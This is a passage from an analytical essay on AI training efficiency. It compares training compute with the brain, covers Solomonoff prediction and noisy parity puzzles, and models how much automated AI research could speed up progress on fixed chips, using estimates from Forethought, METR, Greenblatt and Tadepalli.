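The smaller gap could have two explanations. If the 2026 models are about as capable as the GPT-6 that Forethought imagined, developers have already gained three of the 12 orders of magnitude. If they are less capable, a model that matches people might still need far more than 10^26 FLOP with current methods, which would widen the gap again.

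Some of the remaining inefficiency is deliberate. According to Patel and Han, leading models train on up to 100 times as much text for their size as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller network is cheaper to run afterwards. By the Chinchilla formula, training at 100 times the recommended ratio takes about five times the minimum compute needed to reach the same loss. A developer could avoid the extra training compute without any new idea, but its model would cost more to run.

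### Is the brain a fair comparison?

One objection is that evolution did part of the brain's training. A newborn's brain already has structure shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which counting only the brain's computation over a billion seconds leaves out. Counting the computation of all the animal brains that ever lived would make today's training runs look very efficient.

The human genome is too small to contain a trained brain. It has about three billion letters at two bits each, or six billion bits, while a brain has at least 10^14 synapses. Evolution must mostly have supplied the wiring plan, the learning rules and the drives. This work is closer to designing a network and its optimizer than to pretraining it. The operation count for a training run also leaves out the experiments that went into its design. People also learn skills too recent for evolution to have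 prepared them for, such as programming.

The objection still has some force, because a small amount of inherited information could replace a lot of experience. If each word carries 5 to 10 bits, the 100 million words a child might hear carry 0.5 to 1 billion bits. The genome holds more than that, although only part of it concerns the brain and an even smaller part can concern language.

A second problem is that no operation in the brain corresponds to a FLOP. Carlsmith estimates a speed that would be sufficient to match the brain, and stresses that this is not a unique "equivalent". A cleverer program might do the same work with far fewer FLOP. In that case 10^24 would be too high, and training would be further from the best possible method than the table suggests. His estimate also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, but real chips are often limited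 by both. Even on a chip, FLOP are not all alike, but operation counts treat a 4-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one as equal.

People and models also learn different things. By 30, a person has learned to walk, recognize faces and handle objects. These skills take up much of the brain's computation, and a text model never has to learn them. The model learns dozens of languages and the contents of more documents than anyone could read. The ratio of their operation counts ignores these differences, so it can support a claim like "within a few orders of magnitude" but can't show whether a particular model is twice or half as efficient as a person.

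### Efficient with words, extravagant with operations

The brain's clearest advantage is how little data it needs. The organizers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children learn their language from fewer than 100 million words. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. The table compares the child with V3, assuming the child's brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s.

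| | Child up to age 13 | DeepSeek V3 | V3 relative to the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | under 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^13 | over 100,000× |
| Operations | 4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8× |
| Operations per word | over 4 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^11 | under 1/13,000 |

V3 needed about 100,000 times as many words as the human brain, but less than 10 times as much computation. The brain therefore uses far more computation than V3 for each word, although most of it goes to other things, such as vision.

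Children also get information from sight, touch and other people's reactions, so word counts understate their data. The optic nerves carry roughly ten million bits a second, or nearly 3 × 10^15 bits over 13 years of waking hours, which is several times as much raw data as V3's text. Most of this visual data is repetitive, however, and blind children learn to speak fluently without it. Models have not easily benefited from added images either. In BabyLM's 2024 track for models that learn from both images and text, no entry beat the organizers' baselines.

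Models can learn more from text alone than standard training suggests. The main track of the BabyLM contest limits training data to 100 million words. The organizers reported that the 2023 winners did better on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. These tests cover grammar and fairly simple comprehension, so a good score doesn't require a large model's knowledge.

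The winners achieved this partly by training on the same text many times. After the 2024 contest, the organizers found that entries using more computation tended to score higher, even with the same amount of text. In 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the data. Without such a limit, scores depended partly on how much computation each team had available.

Kim and colleagues studied this trade directly in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They limited the training text to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. With ordinary training, as they made more passes over the text and used larger networks, the networks eventually memorized it and got worse at predicting new text. Making weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual prevented this. They then trained several networks from different random starts and averaged their predictions, which lowered the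 loss further. They estimated that the combined method could ultimately match the standard one with 5.2 times less data. A single smaller network trained to imitate the group kept much of the benefit from averaging.

This kind of data efficiency can require much more computation. Training five networks of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, with 16 passes each, takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training one network of 300 million parameters once on 5.2 times as much text takes about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP. If the two results were equally good, the first approach would use about 70 times as much computation to avoid collecting about five times as much text.

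That trade-off is a bad one for a developer with a fixed stock of chips and plenty of text, and copying the way the brain learns would slow training down. It becomes a good one when useful text runs out. Patel and Han point out that the internet isn't growing fast enough to keep supplying better data and that developers can filter a fixed collection only so far. They have no evidence that leading labs have hit this limit, since the labs also train on text written by models. Patel and Han did not test how well that works.

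### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that gives a precise answer to how little data any learner could manage with. It uses every possible computer program that assigns probabilities to the next symbol in a sequence. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. The predictor takes the weighted average of all the programs' predictions, then multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the symbol that arrived.

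Suppose one program is 3 bits long and always predicts 1 with certainty, while another is 5 bits long and treats 0 and 1 as equally likely. The first starts with four times the weight of the second, and after three 1s in a row it has 32 times the weight. If a 0 then appears, the first program's weight drops to zero, and predictions depend only on the second.

If the source of the text is itself a program, its shortest version has some length K. That program is among those in the average, with a starting weight of 2^(−K). The predictor therefore gives any text at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true source gives it. Taking negative logarithms turns this into a limit on the loss:

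predictor's total loss ≤ source's total loss + K × ln 2

The last term is the most the predictor can lose over the entire text by not knowing the source in advance. It doesn't grow with the length of the text, so the average excess loss per token falls towards zero.

The implications for language depend on K, which nobody knows. If a one-megabyte program could describe the source of a child's language, K would be 8 million bits and the total excess loss would be at most 5.5 million. That averages about 0.04 per token over the roughly 130 million tokens a child hears, so the ideal predictor would do almost as well as the source itself. If the program took a gigabyte, the limit would be about 42 per token, which is too high to be useful because guessing at random among 100,000 tokens gives a loss of only 11.5.

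An ideal predictor could easily learn even the larger program from the amount of text that large models use. Over V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, its loss would average at most 0.0004 above the minimum. If a real network's loss averaged 0.3 above the minimum during such a run (an illustrative figure), its total excess would be 800 times the ideal predictor's maximum. In principle, then, current methods could be wasting nearly all of the information in their data.

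But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Its predictions depend on every possible program, including those that run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of those. Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the calculation possible in principle, but leaves far too many programs to try. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, strings of 100 bits, which is only enough to store about 12 characters of text. Spending a single operation on each string would take 10,000 times as much computation as a 10^26 FLOP training run.

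Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal version of the compressor in Pachocki's account of pretraining, but it is ideal only in its use of data.

### The floor under the loss

The irreducible loss in a scaling law, E, is meant to represent the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal predictor. If half of all writers would continue a sentence with one word and half with another, no predictor can be certain which comes next. In information theory, this uncertainty is called entropy.

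Researchers can't measure that floor directly, so they fit a curve to the losses of models well above it and extend the curve to infinite compute. The floor is 1.69 per token in the Chinchilla formula, while Gundlach and colleagues used 1.9 for their own data. A model with a loss of 2.0 would be 0.31 above the first floor but only 0.10 above the second. A fitted floor also depends on the kind of network used. A better design might have a lower floor, and so might a model that can read more of the preceding text, because a token that looks random after one paragraph may be easy to predict from the earlier chapters of the book.

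Each new model's loss sets an upper limit on the floor. According to 机器之心, the loss on OpenAI's fixed sample of its own code fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model, so the floor for that sample is at most 0.732. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a decline of 0.156 per year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 per year before that. At the newer rate the loss would reach zero in less than five years, but some of the code must be unpredictable, so the decline has to slow before then.

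Even then, the models could still be improving. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult problem, and a model raises its probability of getting such tokens right from 1% to 99%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0005. A large gain in ability could therefore bring the loss only slightly closer to the floor.

### When the data contain an answer that is hard to find

A puzzle called hidden parity shows that a learner can have enough data and still be unable to learn from it. Each example is a string of 100 random bits with a label. The label is 1 if an odd number of five particular bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to discover which five bits matter.

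There are about 75 million ways to choose five bits out of 100. Each label provides at most one bit of information, and 2^26 is about 67 million, so about 26 examples carry enough information to identify the right choice. The obvious way to find it is to try all 75 million.

A guess with four of the five bits right matches the labels half the time, the same as a guess with none right. Neural networks learn by making small changes that slightly improve their predictions, and here almost no small change improves them.

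With about 100 examples instead of 26, the learner can skip the search and use ordinary algebra for solving linear equations, which takes less than a million simple operations. Adding two examples bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, produces another valid example, and its label is the sum of the two original labels under the same rule. By combining examples this way, the learner can produce strings that contain a single 1, whose labels show whether that bit matters.

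The difference is much greater for larger puzzles. With 20 relevant bits out of 1,000, about 138 examples carry enough information, but there are 3 × 10^41 combinations to try. A 10^26 FLOP training run could not check even a trillionth of them. Solving the same puzzle with algebra takes about 1,000 examples and fewer than a billion operations.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, each label provides about half a bit of information instead of one, so the 100-bit puzzle still requires only about 200 examples. But the algebra no longer works, because adding examples also combines their errors. The sum of 50 examples has the right label only 50.0007% of the time, barely better than chance.

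For the 100-bit puzzle, a learner can get around this by picking 100 examples and hoping that all their labels are correct. That happens about once in 38,000 attempts, which a computer can easily make. With 1,000 examples, it happens about once in 6 × 10^45 attempts. Some encryption schemes depend on the unproven assumption that large noisy puzzles of this kind have no fast solution. A cleverer algorithm could make them easy to solve, as algebra does when there is no noise.

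### What carries over to language

Language is much easier to learn than parity because partial knowledge helps. A network that has learned only how common each word is can predict better than chance. Learning grammar improves its predictions further, and learning facts about the world improves them again. Measured losses fall smoothly over many orders of magnitude of compute. If most of language were like hidden parity, loss would stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly.

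Some text can be predicted well only with a great deal of computation. For example, a document might print a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The number determines the factors, so an ideal predictor with unlimited time would predict them with certainty. A real model that can't factor the number will have a high loss on them. The lowest loss that any practical learner can reach is therefore above the entropy of the text, by an amount that nobody has measured.

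Solomonoff's guarantee can't fill that gap, because it puts no limit on computation. The brain is an actual learner, so it provides evidence about how much computation learning takes. If Carlsmith's range is right, 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP is enough to learn what a person learns, given the genome's head start and a person's experience. Further savings of up to about 10,000-fold on a 10^26 FLOP run are therefore plausible, though the range also allows for none. Savings beyond the brain's level may also be possible, but Forethought's estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude is mostly guesswork about learners that nobody has built.

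## Which kind of gain runs out first when AI does the research?

Gains from using hardware better run out first. A well-run cluster could still get two or three times as much from its hardware, which equals five to seven months of progress at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmarks. Gains in learning per operation could continue for years, though nobody knows whether automated researchers can keep finding them without more chips. Using hardware better also helps them find better learning methods, because they can run more experiments on the same chips.

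### Ceilings converted into time

A one-time gain is worth a certain amount of ordinary progress:

years of progress = ln(size of the gain) ÷ ln(yearly rate of progress)

The hard limit for a GB200 cluster that runs at 40% MFU in 16-bit arithmetic is a tenfold speedup. At sixfold progress a year, a tenfold gain takes ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The table also uses the lower rate of about threefold a year that researchers found when they measured progress by loss.

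| Remaining gain | Worth at 3× a year | Worth at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2×, realistic systems gain | 8 months | 5 months |
| 3×, optimistic systems gain | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10×, hard limit on a GB200 | 25 months | 15 months |
| 10,000×, largest plausible gap between a 10^26 FLOP run and the brain | 8 years | 5 years |
| 10^11×, midpoint of Forethought's range once AI has automated AI research | 23 years | 14 years |

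The last two rows are much less certain than the first three. Carlsmith's range for the brain is wide enough that there may be no gap. Forethought's simulations use a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. That range is mostly guesswork, and its midpoint of 11 is slightly lower than Forethought's separate estimate of 12.

The table gives the size of each gain but not how long it would take to find. If AI agents raised a cluster's throughput by 10% a month, they would use up a possible twofold gain in just over seven months and a threefold gain in less than a year.

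A bounded gain raises the level of progress but cannot keep it growing. What a fixed cluster achieves in a month of training is

useful training = chips × operations per chip × learning per operation

Suppose learning per operation improves sixfold every year, and kernel engineers double the operations per chip in the first year and then find no further gains. Useful training grows 12-fold in the first year and sixfold in each later year, or about 16,000-fold over five years. A forecaster who extended the first year's rate would predict about 250,000-fold. The slowdown after the first year would also look like a slump in research, even though learning methods were still improving sixfold a year.

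### What busier chips do for research

A permanent rise in throughput also speeds up the search for better learning methods. Ryan Greenblatt proposed the model of research speed that Tadepalli uses, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research speed ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling throughput on the same chips has the same effect as doubling research compute, so research speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37. A tenfold increase in throughput would speed it up by a factor of 2.8.

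This indirect effect can outgrow the direct one. If learning per operation were improving sixfold a year, research at 1.37 times the speed would improve it about 11.6-fold a year. After 13 months, the additional learning progress would match the gain from the doubled throughput. This calculation assumes good ideas don't become harder to find, but they probably do.

Better kernels can also help the automated researchers, which run on chips too. The exponents in Greenblatt's model sum to one, so doubling both labour and research compute doubles the speed of research. But labour in this model means how fast each researcher works, and a kernel that raises throughput often just lets a company run more copies of an agent. Redwood Research stresses that hiring more people to work in parallel is much less useful than making everyone faster.

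The exponents are one person's judgment. Greenblatt considers it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, but also that they are the reverse, and trusts the general form only for changes of less than about 30-fold. Doubling throughput speeds up research by a factor of 1.23 if the compute exponent is 0.3, and by a factor of 1.62 if it is 0.7.

Researchers' guesses suggest a low exponent. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% slower with a tenth of their compute, whereas Greenblatt's preferred exponent implies a slowdown of about 65%. The researchers' guess corresponds to an exponent of 0.22, which would mean that doubling throughput speeds up research by only 17%. However, people who have always had plenty of compute may underestimate how much they depend on it.

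### When more researchers can't replace chips

Greenblatt's formula lets a company make up for scarce compute with enough extra labour. A more general formula allows for other possibilities:

research speed = (0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labour and compute both equal 1 at their current levels. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), measures how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, σ approaches 1 and the formula approaches Greenblatt's. At σ = 0, research goes only as fast as the scarcer input allows.

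| Elasticity of substitution | 2× throughput, same labour | 10× labour, same throughput | Further speedup from 2× throughput once labour is 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 1.4× | 4.8× | 1.2× |
| 1 (Greenblatt's model) | 1.4× | 3.5× | 1.4× |
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.3× | 2.0× | 1.8× |
| 0 (no substitution) | 1× | 1× | 2× |

If labour and compute substitute poorly for each other, a systems gain is worth more to a lab with plenty of researchers than to one that is short of them. A lab with many automated researchers would therefore benefit greatly from keeping its chips busier, but the limit on how busy they can get would also hold it back more. If labour and compute can't substitute at all, ten times the labour and three times the throughput make research three times as fast, and adding more labour doesn't speed it up further.

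Published estimates of σ don't settle which row is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated it from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Labour and compute were strong substitutes in the baseline model, but σ was near zero when the model accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The sample is small, and the study had to construct its own measures of research compute and wages. Its authors want to run controlled trials, which could measure σ more directly.

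*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes, partly to simplify the mathematics, that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and on how many ideas researchers have already used up, but not on labour. If the assumption is right, adding automated researchers to a fixed cluster will not speed up that progress unless they make the cluster faster.

### Returns to software research

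Whether progress can sustain itself on fixed chips depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes two opposing forces. Better AI does more research, which leads to better AI, but researchers find the easy improvements first. The parameter r measures the balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

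If AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice the labour. When r is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the labour available, so progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before because the labour supply grows too slowly.

Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for the limits that fixed compute puts on experiments. In its model, each doubling of software takes a fixed multiple of the time the last one took:

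multiple = 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p reflects how much research speeds up when labour increases. If p is 0.3, for illustration, and r is 1.2, each doubling takes 3% less time than the one before, so the eleventh takes 71% as long as the first. If r is 0.7 instead, the eleventh takes 2.4 times as long as the first.

A one-time systems gain doesn't change r in this model. Doubling throughput multiplies the speed of research by the same factor at every stage. With Greenblatt's factor of 1.37, each milestone arrives in 73% of the time it would otherwise have taken. Whether progress was going to fizzle out or accelerate, it still does so, but sooner.

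An approaching ceiling lowers r. Forethought models this by subtracting the same amount from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, r falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If software can improve by 11 orders of magnitude, acceleration would last until it had improved about 70-fold. If systems work started with the same r but had a tenfold ceiling, its r would fall below 1 after only a 1.47-fold gain. Forethought warns that this model of the ceiling is very specific and could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

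Forethought's simulations start from AI that can fully automate the research, with 900 times the cognitive labour of the human staff. They give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. The median initial speedup in software progress is eightfold. Greenblatt's labour exponent would give a speedup of about 42-fold for the same increase in labour, so Forethought's median implies much stronger bottlenecks than extrapolating his formula directly.

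Two newer papers find the balance closer or unfavourable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the feedback into two parts. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks (capability) and use less compute on the tasks it can already do (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

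Both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model covers only the compute that runs the automated researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments could still prevent the acceleration.

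The efficiency return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. An estimate of 1.07 is so close to 1 that including even a small share of gains from better hardware use could be what puts it above 1. If a tenth of the measured efficiency growth came from busier chips or shorter number formats, removing it would lower the return to 0.96. Most of the studies behind such estimates count operations, which excludes these gains, but studies that measure time or cost include them.

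*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency by the compute needed for a given ability. As a simple measure, it suggests the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss, which fell by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026. That figure combines both kinds of gain. Better learning accounts for a factor of only 30 to 40, or a little over half of the total on a logarithmic scale. An r of 1.2 calculated from the 700-fold figure would therefore be about 0.65 if only the learning gains were counted.

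Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index as their measure of AI ability. In it, progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which is too low, though it has been rising. They also note that these returns change over time, so a period of acceleration can end. A burst of kernel improvements could produce such a temporary acceleration.

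### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much AI already speeds up its own development. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

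Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the period from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The scores come from well-specified tasks, so progress on less clearly defined work could be slower.

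METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing.

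If AI did cause the doubling, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that better methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes compute as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of the current speedup to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold.

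Tadepalli objects that METR's 80% leaves out research compute. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a company has good reason to give them K times as much compute to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, research then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, so on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in that proportion attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute.

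A company can increase its compute for experiments without enlarging its flagship runs any faster than before, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, according to You. One researcher METR interviewed described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" (quoted in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post).

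However, the equal increase in compute is an assumption, and Tadepalli had no access to Anthropic's actual allocation. Extra chips cost more when a company has to take them from customers or training. If the cost of extra compute rose steeply, Anthropic would have bought less of it, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. According to Barlark, that share reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

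Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Without AI, Anthropic might have had no use for the additional research compute, so METR could reasonably credit the effects of that compute to AI. Tadepalli's division is more useful for a lab with a fixed stock of chips. If the shares apply on a logarithmic scale, the speedup from AI is about 1.7 times with METR's 80% and about 1.3 times with Tadepalli's 44%. The lower figure is closer to what AI would have achieved without the extra chips.

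### Two histories that fit the same figures

Neither account shows how much of the acceleration came from using chips better and how much from learning more per operation. If METR measured training compute in operations, its finding rules out the possibility that faster kernels sped up progress simply by fitting more operations into the flagship runs. If it measured GPU-hours, the finding doesn't rule that out. In either case, faster kernels could have helped by allowing more experiments.

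Greenblatt thinks about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from training compute. With that split, making overall progress 1.9 times as fast requires algorithms to improve about 2.35 times as fast. If the efficiency and budget of experiments stayed the same, AI must have made researchers about 4.7 times as productive. If agents had also doubled the throughput of experiments, making researchers about 2.7 times as productive would have been enough.

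The two histories imply different futures because in the second, more than a third of the acceleration in algorithms, on a logarithmic scale, came from a source close to its limit. The company could keep the faster experiments but couldn't keep doubling their speed, so further acceleration would have to come from labour or more chips.

Tadepalli's research compute obscures the same difference, because a company can double it by buying twice as many chips or by having agents double the throughput of the chips it owns. In the second case, the acceleration attributed to "compute" also comes from AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide spending among labour, data and compute. To separate the two kinds of gain, companies would also have to report how many operations their experiments perform per GPU-hour.

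### Early gains that fade

Automated researchers will probably exhaust systems gains early because testing a kernel costs about $0.10, while a careful comparison of two learning methods can cost thousands of dollars.

The results so far fit this expectation. In Anthropic's training-code test, models' average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, but when Anthropic repeated the test under uniform conditions, its June model improved on April's by only 14%. CAKE's agents gained a median of about 4% on kernels that experts had already optimized. An agent can repeat that kind of search across all of a company's code, including experiments that no engineer had time to tune, but after that there is little left to find.

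This pattern could mislead anyone who judges AI research by its first results. Suppose a company's agents double throughput in six months but find few new learning methods. Their early record would look excellent, but it would be very weak evidence of how the following year would go. The slow progress on learning methods would be equally weak evidence that those methods had run out, because many of the experiments would take longer to run and interpret.

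### What new chips renew

A company that keeps buying new chips never quite finishes improving how efficiently it uses them. Kernels written for older chips leave more of each new generation's peak performance unused, so AI agents have new inefficiencies to remove.

But these gains mostly restore utilization. Suppose a chip's peak speed doubles every two years, and each time utilization drops from 40% to 27% until engineers bring it back to 40%. Each recovery is a real speedup of about 1.5 times, and five of them over ten years multiply to about 7.6. Yet utilization is still 40% at the end, and useful operations per chip have grown 32-fold only because the peak is 32 times higher.

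The engineers' work is valuable because without it the company would have received much less than the 32-fold gain it paid for. Agents that retune the software in two weeks instead of two years would also give the company more useful time on each generation of hardware. But they can't keep shortening that delay for long, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips gets no new hardware to retune for.

### What cheap kernels open up

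Kernel writing can remain useful on fixed chips even after utilization stops rising, because each new learning method needs its own code. Suppose a new method halves the operations needed to reach a given loss, but its prototype runs them at a third of the usual speed. Training then takes 1.5 times as long as before, and a researcher who judges methods by training time rejects it. If an agent then writes a kernel that reaches 80% of the usual speed, training becomes 1.6 times as fast as under the old method.

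MFU falls from 40% to 32% in this example, so a company that watched only utilization would think its systems work had gone backwards. The limit on utilization restricts how fast the new method can run, but the method can still halve the number of operations. If researchers found such a method every year, agents would have useful kernels to write every year.

The continuing growth would still come from learning more per computation. The kernel lets a company get the gain from a method that learns better, but it can't produce a gain if the method learns no better. It also can't help methods that the hardware itself handles badly. Nobody knows how many good ideas researchers have rejected just because the code was slow.

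### The need for large experiments

Gains from learning more per computation could stall long before any theoretical limit if finding them takes large experiments. Epoch AI notes that much of the past gain may come from a few changes whose benefit depends on scale. A lab with a fixed number of chips can run few of the large tests needed to find more such changes.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% MFU performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, enough for about 126 test runs of 10^25 FLOP if it did nothing else. Suppose one test in 50 finds a method with a compute multiplier of 1.2. The cluster would then improve learning per computation about 1.6-fold a year, however many ideas its automated researchers had waiting. Doubling MFU to 80% would raise that to about 2.5-fold, but MFU could not double again.

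Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too, so each generation of methods can speed up the search for the next. This argument holds for experiments that need a model of a certain ability. If a tenfold learning gain lets a 10^24 FLOP run match an old 10^25 FLOP model, a researcher can test a new form of reinforcement learning on an equally capable model using a tenth of the pretraining compute.

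Better learning doesn't increase the number of tests a cluster can run at a fixed size, because finding out how a method behaves in a run of 10^25 operations still takes 10^25 operations. Keeping the chips busier does increase it. A company could avoid the problem by using its learning gains to make flagship runs smaller instead of training stronger models. A full-scale test would then take less computation, but the company's models would be less capable than its chips could have made them.
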